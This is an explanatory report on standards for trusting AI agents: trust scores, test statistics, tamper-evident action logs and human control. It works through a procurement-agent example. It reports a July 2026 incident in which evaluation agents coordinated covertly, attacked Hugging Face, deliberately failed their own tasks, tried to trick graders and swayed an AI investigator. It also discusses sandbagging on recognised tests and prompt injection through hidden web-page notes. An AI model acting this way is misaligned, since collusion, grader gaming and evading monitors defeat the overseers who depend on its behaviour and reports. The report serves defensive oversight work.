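Identity, security and reputation are each different from trustworthiness. A verified identity shows the supplier which agent it is dealing with, and perhaps who runs it. ITU lists security as one ingredient of trust, alongside privacy, safety and resilience, but an agent that is secure against hijacking may still misread "next Saturday". Reputation is a public assessment of the agent's past behaviour. It is evidence of trustworthiness, as are the supplier's own experience with the agent and any facts the supplier can learn before the first order. This evidence can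 mislead, because an excellent agent may be too new to have a reputation, and a well-known one may keep its good reputation for weeks after a new model has made it worse.

The World Bank has a more practical list for public services. According to Biometric Update, it expects a trustworthy agent to meet these conditions:

- It has its own verifiable identity and a link to a known provider.
- It acts under a clear, limited and revocable grant.
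- It has passed tests before deployment, and somebody monitors it afterwards.
- Users know when it acts for them and what they are approving.
- People who cannot or do not want to use agents still have a non-digital route to the service.
- Its actions leave tamper-proof records, with clear liability and a path to redress.

Most of these conditions concern the arrangements around the agent, and only testing and monitoring produce evidence about how it behaves. An agent could meet all the other conditions and still fill in half its forms incorrectly, although the people affected could at least find out who was responsible and get compensation.

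### Trust that changes over time

The focus group's terms of reference describe trust as dynamic and time-bound. A 2017 ITU Recommendation made the same point with the example of Alice, who trusts Bob for a year and stops on the day she finds out that he lied. This matters more for agents because a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight and hostile text can redirect the agent halfway through a job.

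ITU proposes to study four stages of trust and to set out the conditions and evidence that each one requires. That evidence is still to be defined. For the furniture supplier, it might look like this:

| Stage | What the supplier does | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Accepts a first order of up to €300 | A verified operator, a valid grant, and test results for this version of the agent on this kind of task |
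| Evaluation | Compares each new order with earlier ones | Its own records of orders and returns, the current status of the agent's credentials, and notice of any change of model |
| Degradation | Lowers the limit to €50 or asks the buyer to confirm each order | Several wrong orders, an unexplained change in behaviour, or test results that are out of date |
| Revocation | Refuses all orders from the agent | Confirmed fraud or hijacking, or a warning from the operator |

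Degradation is the most useful addition, because a certificate is either valid or not. A supplier with only those two options will probably tolerate a mediocre agent for too long and then cut it off completely. If it can lower the agent's limit instead, the supplier can keep the business while it finds out what went wrong.

ITU's list has no stage for restoring trust. If a fake product page fools an agent once and the vendor fixes the fault, the agent needs some way to get its €300 limit back. Otherwise its operator has good reason to register it under a new identity, and the supplier would then lose the record of what happened.

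### The trust control plane

In a computer network, the control plane is the part that decides where data should go, as opposed to the part that carries it. The ITU uses "trust control plane" for the components that make and enforce trust decisions while agents run. Its terms of reference name the main pieces but don't yet specify them. For a €290 desk, they might work together like this:

1. The order reaches an enforcement point, a program in front of the supplier's ordering system, which holds the order.
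2. The enforcement point sends the details to a decision point. These include the agent's identifier, its grant, the item, the price and the delivery address.
3. The decision point checks the agent's identity and whether the grant covers the order. It also looks at the context, such as an unusual hour or a new server, and at recent behaviour, such as two returns this week.
4. It applies the supplier's rules and answers "allow", "block" or "allow if the buyer confirms".
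5. The enforcement point carries out the decision.
6. The decision point passes the result to other parties, such as the assistant that engaged the procurement agent, and they update their own assessments.

Companies already do much of this with policy engines, at least for their own systems, but sharing the result with other companies is harder. If a Polish supplier receives a warning about an agent from a Spanish competitor, it cannot easily tell whether the agent is faulty or the competitor wants the agent to buy elsewhere. The warning would need a signature, a reason, some evidence and an expiry date.

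An agent that one supplier has blocked can keep ordering from the others until they receive a warning. But if every supplier obeys warnings automatically, a false alarm that spreads quickly can shut an honest agent out of the whole market within seconds. It seems safer for each supplier to lower an agent's limit when it receives an outside warning, and to refuse all orders only on evidence that it has checked.

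ITU's 2025 workshop report described a more ambitious control plane, which could set objectives for its agents and included a stop button and a "let-go button" for people. An operator could use such a system for its own agents, but a supplier can't set objectives for somebody else's agent. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, told ITU that the standardization work needed for agents is comparable in scope to the OSI model, the four-decade-old reference model for computer networks. That comparison doesn't seem exaggerated for a control plane that works across companies.

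### Behavioural signals

An agent's recent behaviour is the newest input to the decision about whether to trust it, and ITU proposes a taxonomy and a data model for this behaviour. The proposal covers baselines of normal behaviour, deviations from them, and inferring intent from sequences of actions.

If the procurement agent usually places two orders a day for delivery to one address, that is its baseline, and 40 orders in an hour would be a deviation. Sequences are harder to interpret. An agent might open its own order page and then try the order numbers just before and after its own. Each step is only a page request, but together they suggest the agent is looking for other customers' data, although it could also have mistyped a number.

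William Zhang of the World Bank argues that monitoring has to act as a safety net, because agents can improvise and nobody can write rules in advance for everything they might do. According to Biometric Update, he wants records of what agents do and which tools they call. The supplier would see little of this activity, because it sees only what happens on its own site. The operator has the rest of the information and may not want to share it with a company it is bargaining with.

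Even a good detector produces many false alarms when real problems are rare. If a marketplace receives 10,000 orders a day and two come from hijacked agents, a detector that catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 102 alarms, of which 100 are false. At five minutes per alarm, a person needs more than eight hours to check them all. If the marketplace blocks all 102 orders automatically, it turns away 100 honest customers.

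### The July 2026 incident

Monitoring agents one at a time can miss what they do together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them coordinated over an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack that compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Biometric Update reports these figures from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. OpenAI called the episode the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

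Verified identities would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI already knew that the agents were its own. Each agent's activity might not have raised suspicion either, since 70,000 messages among 1,200 agents is an average of only 58 each. But these agents weren't supposed to communicate at all, so a monitor that checked each one for messages could have raised an alarm at the first. Part of the lesson is to enforce simple rules on individual agents.

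The best evidence for monitoring the group as well as each agent comes from agents that accepted failing their own tasks to help the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the line "We should obey collective" from one agent's written reasoning. The agent tried to delay, then apparently became convinced and ran an experiment that would make it fail its own task. A score based on individual results would have marked this agent as a weak performer and missed its contribution to the attack.

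Signs that agents are acting as a group could include messages between agents that have no task in common, many agents contacting the same unfamiliar service, or an unusual step that spreads from one agent to the next. These signs also cause false alarms. For example, when popular tickets go on sale, a concierge company's thousand agents will all legitimately contact the shop in the same minute. An operator could reduce false alarms by declaring in advance which of its agents work together, so that undeclared coordination is easier to spot.

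Even after the episode, investigators had trouble establishing what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on one week of an episode that lasted about two months. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the hacking. They did not notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have detected it. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Any control plane that uses one model to judge another may have the same problem.

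The incident shows that a large group of agents can do this, but it is weak evidence of how often commercial agents will. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agents were also working on hacking problems, some of which were impossible to solve. However, OpenAI ran all of the agents and could in principle see everything they did, whereas no single company could see the whole group if 1,200 agents belonged to 20 companies.

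According to ITU-T, the ITU's existing test standard for agents, F.748.46, focuses on what individual agents can do. The ITU's new focus group is considering work on how agents behave collectively.

### Turning trust into a number

Suppliers that want to share what they know about an agent need a common way to express it, and the ITU has long favoured a number. In its 2017 Recommendation, a "trust index" combines several indicators into one value. In one example, a hard drive sends a document to someone's smartphone only if the index is above a threshold. ITU-T's *A trust index model for information and communication technology infrastructures and services* (2021) describes the indicators in detail but gives no method for calculating the index. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and compute different values from the same facts.

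For agents, ITU-T Study Group 17 is preparing a technical report, XSTR.atcp. The group says the report will define how a trust score is structured, how to represent its confidence interval, and how to combine scores when several agents work together. It will also define signed "trust-assertion atoms" tied to an agent's verified identity. For example, the procurement agent might carry an atom recording that a named laboratory tested it on furniture orders in October and gave it a score of 0.998.

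The draft's original title referred to cryptographic primitives for "enhancing AI agent trustworthiness". *Proposed revised text for draft new Technical Report ITU-T XSTR.atcp* (2026), submitted in August by the Ukrainian company Management Company Elixir, uses the title "Agent trust confidence primitives". The new title is more accurate, because signing a score doesn't improve the agent or make the score correct.

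Other proposals already use different scales. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an individual submission to the IETF, has a behavioural score from 0 to 1 and a separate set of three tiers based on how the agent registered. A badly behaved agent can therefore be in the top tier if it met the registration requirements. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), another individual submission, uses five levels and relates trust to a particular action, its size and the other party. A supplier that receives a 0.8 from one system and a level 3 from the other has no obvious way to compare them.

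Five more drafts from Study Group 17 could supply parts of a score or make use of one:

| Draft | Planned content | Relation to a trust score |
|---|---|---|
| X.sr-AI | Security requirements for AI systems in general | A minimum that an agent should meet before anyone scores it |
| XSTR.ltf-AAI | The landscape of trust frameworks for agents | Could show which existing methods are worth reusing |
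| XSTR.sem-AIA | Security indicators and tests for an agent's perception, planning, memory and action | Could supply the measurements |
| X.Max-trust | Principles and architecture for trust in telecommunication networks that use agents | Could use scores in running decisions |
| XSTR.magAI-behavior | Controls on emergent and misaligned behaviour in one agent or several | Covers group behaviour that individual scores miss |

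ITU-T's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025) gives December 2027 as the target for XSTR.sem-AIA, so the score format could be ready before the tests it should be based on. Those tests measure only security, so a score based on them alone would show whether an attacker can hijack the procurement agent, but not whether the agent can choose a desk.

ITU-T's *A multi-party, agentic, and eXtensible trust framework* (X.Max-trust), which Broadcom and Huawei support, comes closest to addressing the problem of groups of agents. It warns that agents may pursue local goals that conflict with those of the whole network, and that static, centralised security models may be inadequate. But it covers telecommunication networks, where an operator has far more control over agents than a furniture supplier has over its customers' agents.

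### What clean tests can establish

A score has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is testing. If an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

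*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of 3" in drug trials, where it limits how common a side effect can be if no patient in the trial had it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate with 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 a day |
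| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 3.65 million | About 10.9 million | 1 a year |

About 3,000 clean trials support a claim that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions. A busy agent could still make ten mistakes a day within that limit, which may be tolerable for desks but would not be for bank transfers. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that.

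If one trial fails, the tester needs more trials, about 4,740 in total, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this kind of bound to software that controls simulated robots, finds that about 45 runs without a failure can show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a clean test result should change an evaluator's beliefs. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But if an evaluator considers rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, 520 clean answers raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to about 56%. After auditing eight test suites, Kaur concludes they are adequate for frequent harms but several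 orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Using better attacks can be more efficient than running more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attempt is then as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model does not help distinguish them. Kaur chose these rates as examples, and a tester would have to measure them for real agents.

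### The argument for a portable score

Few suppliers can run 3,000 trials on every agent that visits them. If 1,000 suppliers each tested 50 agents, they would need 150 million trials, but if they shared the results, 150,000 would do. This saving is the main attraction of a portable score, which a supplier could accept without repeating the tests. The argument for relying on such a score needs five premises:

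1. The tests resemble what the agent will do in use.
2. The agent's behaviour stays stable after updates.
3. The agent acts the same way whether or not it recognises a test.
4. Suppliers can combine the scores of agents that work together.
5. Vendors will not train their agents to the score.
6. Therefore a supplier can rely on a score from tests that somebody else ran.

Tests can resemble ordinary use fairly well, since a laboratory can copy thousands of real furniture orders, but they resemble attacks much less well. Kaur cites research showing that a model's safe behaviour may not carry over to prompts that have the same meaning but a different structure. A fraudster who finds one wording that works can put it on a thousand product pages, and the agent's average failure rate in a laboratory is then a poor guide to how often it will fail in use. The tests also have to match the job. In ITU's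 2017 text, Alice may trust Bob's financial advice but not his medical advice. Likewise, a good score for buying desks does not show that an agent can be trusted to order medicines.

A change of model makes earlier trials out of date, and repeating them is expensive. A vendor that updates every week and repeats 3,000 trials each time would run 156,000 trials a year. If users can switch between models, each model would need its own score. An agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs can also change without an update. ITU's earlier Recommendation notes that trust indicators change over time. A standard for agents could make a score expire after a few months or as soon as the model changes, but the second rule would work only if vendors had to report the change.

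Test recognition weakens the evidence from trials more than its frequency suggests. Models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, as Kaur notes, and they could just as well behave better than usual. If an agent recognises 90% of the tests and is careful in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials reflect its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/300, or 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. The tester doesn't know which 300 trials count, or even that most of them don't. Adding more tests of the same kind won't help much if the agent recognises those too. Data from real use would avoid this problem, but the failures would then affect real customers.

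Agents' scores can simply be multiplied together only if their failures are independent. In that case, a chain of ten agents that each succeed 99.9% of the time succeeds about 99% of the time. But agents often run on the same model and can fail together. A buyer might use a second agent to check the first, expecting both to fail only once in a million orders. If the same false product page fools both, the real rate could stay close to 1 in 1,000. The OpenAI investigation provides a real example of a checker with this weakness, because rogue agents' reasoning swayed the AI analysis. Since agents that seem harmless alone can cause harm together, XSTR.atcp's procedures for combining scores would also need to include tests of whole groups.

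Vendors will have a strong reason to train their agents to the score once it affects sales. If suppliers turn away agents below 0.95, the vendor of an agent at 0.94 will practise on whatever resembles the test. No trust score for agents seems to matter that much yet, so the evidence is indirect. Agents can also game a test without any encouragement from their vendor. Mother Jones reports that in OpenAI's July evaluations, agents found ways to cheat and tried to trick the automated system that marked their answers. Training on realistic furniture orders may make an agent better at buying furniture, but practice becomes a problem when the test is narrow or predictable. Testers can keep the questions secret and change them often, but that makes it harder for vendors to check whether the marking is fair.

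These objections rule out a single number that applies to an agent everywhere, but a more detailed test result could still be useful. It would give the agent's version, the task, the number of trials and failures, the date and the tester's name. The confidence intervals planned for XSTR.atcp are a good start. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% for an agent with no failures in 50 trials, but about 0.06% for one with none in 5,000.

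A furniture supplier could use such a result to decide whether to accept an agent's first order, and then rely increasingly on its own experience with the agent. It can learn this way because a bad order costs it at most a €290 desk. A bank deciding whether an agent may transfer €1 million cannot wait for a few bad transfers to show whether the agent can be trusted.

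## Keeping records of what an agent did

When an agent makes a costly mistake, the companies involved may disagree about what happened. Suppose nobody has yet found the hidden note on a web page that made a procurement agent send the €290 desk to the wrong address. The supplier can show that the order came with a valid token. The buyer never gave anyone that address, and the company that runs the agent insists its software works. To settle the dispute, they need a record of what the agent did and a reason to believe that record.

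### Action records and other logs

An action record lists an agent's actions on the outside world, such as orders, payments, messages and deletions, in enough detail for an outsider to establish who did what and on whose authority. Engineers keep a debugging log to repair software. For a purchase, the log might show that the supplier's server took nine seconds to respond but omit the buyer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can store that text too. In this case it might read "the buyer has moved, so I'll use the new address". Such reasoning is an unreliable record of why a model acted. When Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI system analysing it. The text can still be a useful clue, and here it would prompt an investigator to ask where the agent had read about a move.

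Somebody explains an agent's actions afterwards, for example by saying that the agent got a false address from a hidden note on the product page. Other people can check that explanation only against records of what the agent read and did.

*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), draft international standard 24970 on logging, uses "log" for nearly all of these records. A log can include inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and notes that people add by hand, so one log can serve both engineers and auditors if it contains what each needs.

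### What an entry must contain

For the desk, an outsider would need roughly the following:

| Field | Entry for the desk | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:06:14 UTC | Whether the permission was still valid |
| Agent | The procurement agent's identifier, its operator and its model version | Who ran the agent, and which version to test |
| Principal | The buyer | Whose money the agent spent |
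| Permission relied on | The token's identifier, its €300 limit and its expiry time | Whether the order was within the limits |
| Tool called | The supplier's ordering service | How the agent placed the order |
| Inputs | The item, price and delivery address, and the product page the agent had read | Where the address came from |
| Result | Order accepted, with its number | Whether the order went through |
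| Human approval | Not required | Whether a person agreed to this order |

The entry should contain the token's identifier but never the token itself, because a thief who read the log could use a token that was still valid.

Small clock errors can matter. If the buyer withdrew permission at 10:06:12 and the agent's clock is five seconds fast, the order actually came before the withdrawal, although the log shows it coming after. The ISO/IEC draft requires a system's documentation to justify the accuracy of its timestamps.

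The inputs are the hardest part to preserve. If a fraudster deletes the hidden note the next day and the log contains only the page's web address, investigators will find a harmless page. The operator therefore needs to save a copy of the page as the agent received it.

Approval records should also show when a required approval was missing. If a log records only the approvals people gave, a reader can't tell an order that needed no approval from one where the agent skipped the check. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards body CEN, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. By that definition, an agent's failure to ask the buyer for a required approval is an event to log.

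Published lists of log fields tend to leave out the permission an agent acted under. *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, from the trade publication TechTarget, recommends recording the "user or AI agent" that initiated an action, along with the model version, tool calls, output and any human intervention. But an entry that names only the user or only the agent can't show that the agent acted for the user, and the list has no field for the permission the action relied on.

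The ISO/IEC draft has a similar gap. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, the details that the draft requires in logs are mostly about errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. An agent that follows a hidden instruction and places a valid order produces no error. The draft does list a user's request and its outcome as events that trigger logging, so the order should leave an entry, but that entry might not mention the €300 limit.

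### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The operator usually keeps the record and may also have the strongest reason to change it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short value, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different value, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two texts with the same value.

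Suppose the procurement company's log has four entries:

- *e*₁: the agent receives a token for one desk of up to €300
- *e*₂: the agent opens the supplier's product page
- *e*₃: the agent orders a €290 desk for delivery to 14 Mill Road
- *e*₄: the supplier confirms the order

The company starts from a fixed value *h*₀ and computes a link for each entry from the previous link and the entry's text:

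*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, *e*₁)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃)
*h*₄ = H(*h*₃, *e*₄)

Now suppose somebody at the company wants to hide the mistake:

1. They change the address in *e*₃ to the buyer's home.
2. An auditor recomputes the third link from the changed entry and gets a value that differs from the stored *h*₃. The fourth link, recomputed from that new value, differs as well.
3. Before the next audit, the company replaces *h*₃ with the new value. The fourth link still fails, because the stored *h*₄ came from the old *h*₃.
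4. The company replaces *h*₄ too, and every check passes.

A longer chain adds little protection, since a laptop can recompute a million links in seconds. A chain that only the operator holds is therefore weak evidence in the operator's favour.

The solution is to give the latest value to someone else. If the company had sent *h*₄ to the supplier at 10:08, the supplier could prove that the rewritten chain ends in a different value. The value reveals practically nothing about the entries, so even a competitor could hold it. Storing one value an hour takes about 280 kilobytes a year.

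The company can still rewrite its newest entries until it lodges the next value, so it makes sense to lodge one immediately after any large payment. The witness must also be independent of the operator. A dishonest operator with two witnesses could lodge a different chain with each and later produce whichever suited it, but the witnesses would discover this if they compared values.

Even a well-witnessed chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the company lodged the value. The chain would still pass every check if the company had written a false entry in the first place or left the order out. The World Bank wants agents to leave tamper-proof records, but the records a hash chain provides are more accurately called "tamper-evident".

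The agent itself can also threaten the record. William Zhang of the World Bank warned that an authenticated agent can wipe a whole database before anyone notices, according to Biometric Update. If the log is in that database, it disappears too. An agent should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them, and the operator should keep a copy on a system that the agent's credentials can't reach. The ISO/IEC draft allows for this, since the logging component can be outside the AI system.

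### Joining the records of several companies

The procurement company's log covers only part of the purchase. The assistant's operator, the authorization server, the supplier and the card issuer have the rest, filed under their own order numbers and account names. A shared trace identifier lets an investigator put the pieces together:

1. The assistant generates a long random number when the buyer makes the request.
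2. It sends this number to the procurement agent, which passes it on to the supplier with the order.
3. Each company writes the number in its own entries, along with an identifier for the step that led to each one.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator asks every company for its entries with that number. The step identifiers show their order, even if the companies' clocks disagree.

W3C's Trace Context standard defines a web header that carries a trace number, which companies already use to follow requests through their own systems. The header is less reliable between companies because it has no signature, so anyone can copy the number from one order and attach it to another. The standard also lets a service at the edge of a secure network replace an incoming number with a new one. This protects the service from hostile requests, but it breaks the trail unless the service records both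 numbers. A standard for agents could require the agent to sign the trace number together with the order.

Suppose the procurement company keeps no records. The assistant's log shows that it handed over a desk order with the buyer's home address. The supplier's log shows that the order arrived four minutes later with a different address. An investigator can conclude that the address changed while the procurement company had the order, but not whether a hidden note, a faulty model or an intruder changed it. If the procurement agent had used an ordering agent from another company, and that company kept no records either, the investigator couldn't tell which of the two companies was to blame.

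If five companies each keep 95% of their entries, and the losses are independent, only about 77% of purchases will have a complete record (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A company may also benefit from keeping no log if the log would have shown that it was at fault. It seems fair to presume that a company with missing records is responsible for what happened in the gap, but a contract or law would have to establish that presumption.

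The ISO/IEC draft is of limited help here because it requires logging functions to connect related entries only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company could easily argue that connecting its entries to a stranger's isn't feasible. ITU-T Study Group 17 plans logging and auditing requirements in its draft X.sr-AIapi, but that draft covers services that offer AI functions, which an ordinary furniture supplier doesn't do.

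Joined records are also easier to use if companies give their fields the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for AI agents with standard names for the agent, the model and the tool it called. The conventions suit engineers looking for slow or failing steps. By default, they leave out the text of prompts and responses, which may be sensitive, and companies often store only a sample of their traces to save money. A 1% sample is usually enough to find a slow server, but it would miss about 99 in 100 disputed orders. To use the conventions for action records, a company would have to keep a record of every order and probably add its own fields for the principal and the permission.

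### The accountability manifest

The AI accountability manifest would supplement logs of an agent's actions with a signed statement of what the agent is supposed to do. Management Company Elixir, the Ukrainian company behind the ITU's draft on trust scores, suggested the idea in May in *Proposed new work item X.aam* (2026). The study group accepted it in June as a technical report, XSTR.aam. The original name, X.aam, suggests that the company wanted a Recommendation.

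The manifest would cryptographically bind an agent's identity to the intent its operator declares and to its operational scope. ITU-T Study Group 17 plans to define a format, procedures for verifying intent, and a way to keep the chain of accountability intact when agents delegate to each other. For the desk, it might work like this:

1. The procurement company signs a statement that its agent buys office furniture for customers, from suppliers in the EU, at up to €1,000 an order.
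2. The agent shows the supplier this manifest along with the buyer's token.
3. If it engages an ordering agent, that agent's manifest refers back to the first one and stays within its scope.
4. After a dispute, an investigator compares the manifest with the action records.

The signature proves that somebody with the company's key signed this text and, if a witness recorded the time, that they signed it before the order. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, since a fraudster who wants to collect card numbers would declare that the agent buys furniture too. An honest company can also be wrong, because hidden text may redirect its agent an hour after the company signs. Software can check whether an order for a kitchen table is outside the declared scope, but it can't check what the operator privately wanted or what goal the model was pursuing when it chose the table. "Intent verification"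 therefore seems too ambitious a name for such a procedure.

A declaration is still useful because it stops the operator from changing its account later. If the agent starts reading other customers' orders, the operator can't claim that this was always part of the service. But this gives operators a reason to be vague, since a statement that the agent "assists customers with purchasing" would cover almost anything it did. A good standard would require specific fields for goods, amounts and recipients, and would give little weight to a general description of purpose.

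### EU law and the logging standards

According to VDE, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the organisation using it oversee its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires the logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

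An agent that only buys furniture would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't help the buyer find out what happened to the desk. Article 12 is more likely to apply to a system that a public authority uses to decide who gets social assistance.

Two standards are meant to turn the article into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 covers general logging, and the CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division is deliberate, because ISO and CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid developing the same standard twice.

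Neither standard was finished by the summer of 2026. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026, and by 5 June the text had reached the final draft stage, with one more vote to come. It was not among the standards that ISO (2026) published in June, and it was still unpublished on 1 August. The European edition is planned for June 2027. CEN sent its own draft for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. If the EU then cites CEN's standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. This presumption gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

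CEN ties some of its requirements to the possible harm. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. This is better than a fixed period when the damage may only become clear months later, as with a wrongly refused benefit.

However, the CEN draft defines traceability as the ability of an authority or the provider to verify from the logs that the system was the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A buyer or supplier would often want to know something else, such as who entered the address, and may not get to see the logs. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft allows outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Without a contract or a court order, the buyer may have to depend on the operator's goodwill.

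### Privacy, cost and volume

The most serious objection to detailed records is privacy. An assistant's log may contain the buyer's address, purchases and email, including messages from people who never agreed to have them logged. Logs can also expose trade secrets. If two agents negotiate the price of a desk, the supplier's record might include the lowest price its agent was allowed to accept.

Most of this information doesn't have to leave the company that holds it. Each company can keep its own entries and release only those with a particular trace number to someone entitled to see them. The ISO/IEC draft also allows companies to limit what they log and how long they keep it.

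Removing the buyer's address from an entry would break the hash chain, so the company can instead hash the address together with a random number and put only the result in the chain. It keeps the address and the random number in a separate file. When it deletes both, the chain still passes every check, and nobody can get the address back from the hash. If the company hashed the address alone, anyone could hash every address in town and look for a match.

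To protect trade secrets, an independent auditor could read the negotiation and report only whether each agent stayed within its mandate. This might work for large contracts, but an audit would cost more than a small purchase such as a €290 desk.

Storing these records can be cheap. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each entry, including a copy of the page it read, takes up 100 kilobytes. A year's entries would take up about 365 gigabytes and, at €0.02 per gigabyte a month, cost about €7 a month to store. If each entry were a one-megabyte screenshot instead, storage would cost about €73 a month.

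Securing and searching the logs probably costs more than storing them. The ISO/IEC draft says that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, and that developers can't fully know what to log until the system is running. So it lets them adjust the level of detail, for example by logging more often during a cyberattack. Developers also have to document what happens when the log runs out of space. The safest response for an agent that spends money is to stop making payments until it can record them again.

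The last problem is that nobody has time to read all the records. The agents in OpenAI's July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, a person would need almost 1,170 hours to read them, or about 29 working weeks.

Most disputes don't require this, because they start from a known event. To find out what happened to the desk, an investigator might need a dozen entries, which the trace number would find. Problems that nobody has noticed yet are harder to find. As with tests, a random sample of about 300 entries will usually reveal a fault that affects 1% of all entries, but it has less than half a percent chance of including a single bad entry among 70,000. For rare acts with serious consequences, such as large payments, it is better to have software list every one for a person to check. The software can do this reliably only if the record has separate fields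 for the type of action and the amount.

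## Keeping a person able to stop an agent

A list of large payments helps a person find a bad one after the money has gone, but to prevent the payment, somebody has to stop the agent in time. ITU has promised frameworks that preserve "meaningful human control" when agents carry out financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure. The phrase comes from a long dispute about weapons, and neither ITU's launch announcement nor the focus group's terms of reference defines it.

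### From weapons to payments

An autonomous weapon picks its own target after a person activates it, and that person may not know what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" for what it thought such weapons might lack. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of somebody who takes part in every attack without meaningful control, because they press a fire button whenever a light comes on and have no other information.

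Article 36 (2016) later listed the elements of meaningful human control, including timely human judgement, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Campaign groups and some states took up the phrase, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The phrase was open to different interpretations, which probably helped it spread. Roff and Moyes (2021) named two of the open questions in *Meaningful Human Control*: whether people should control the technology itself or the wider situation in which they use it, and how much human control engineers can program into a machine in advance.

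Governments still haven't settled these questions for weapons. A conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution a month earlier, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

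A buyer who sends out a shopping agent is in a similar position to the person who activates the weapon, because the buyer doesn't know which shop the agent will pay or when. But agents act far more often than weapons do, and most of their actions are trivial and some are reversible, so "over individual attacks" has no obvious equivalent. If the ITU means control over each transaction, a person has to check every payment. If it means control over the agent as a whole, a spending limit and an off switch might be enough.

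### Reasons and responsibility

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control to be meaningful, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly, and begins to apply them to self-driving cars. The first, usually called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for it.

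A company might use an agent to pay invoices, with the aim of paying real suppliers what it owes them. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a supplier's name with a new account number. If the agent pays it because the format is correct, the first condition fails, because the agent has followed its instructions but not the reason for them. The second condition fails if the engineers assumed the finance department would catch fraud, the finance department assumed the software would, and nobody understood what the agent did with a changed account number.

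This account explains why the person with the fire button lacks control, and it allows for control over systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. But it is much harder to turn into a test, because a laboratory can't list every reason an agent ought to respond to. The people involved may also have conflicting reasons, as when a vendor earns commission on purchases that the user would rather not make. And an agent could respond well to everyone's reasons for years and still have no off switch. It seems more practical for a standard to start from what a person can do to the agent.

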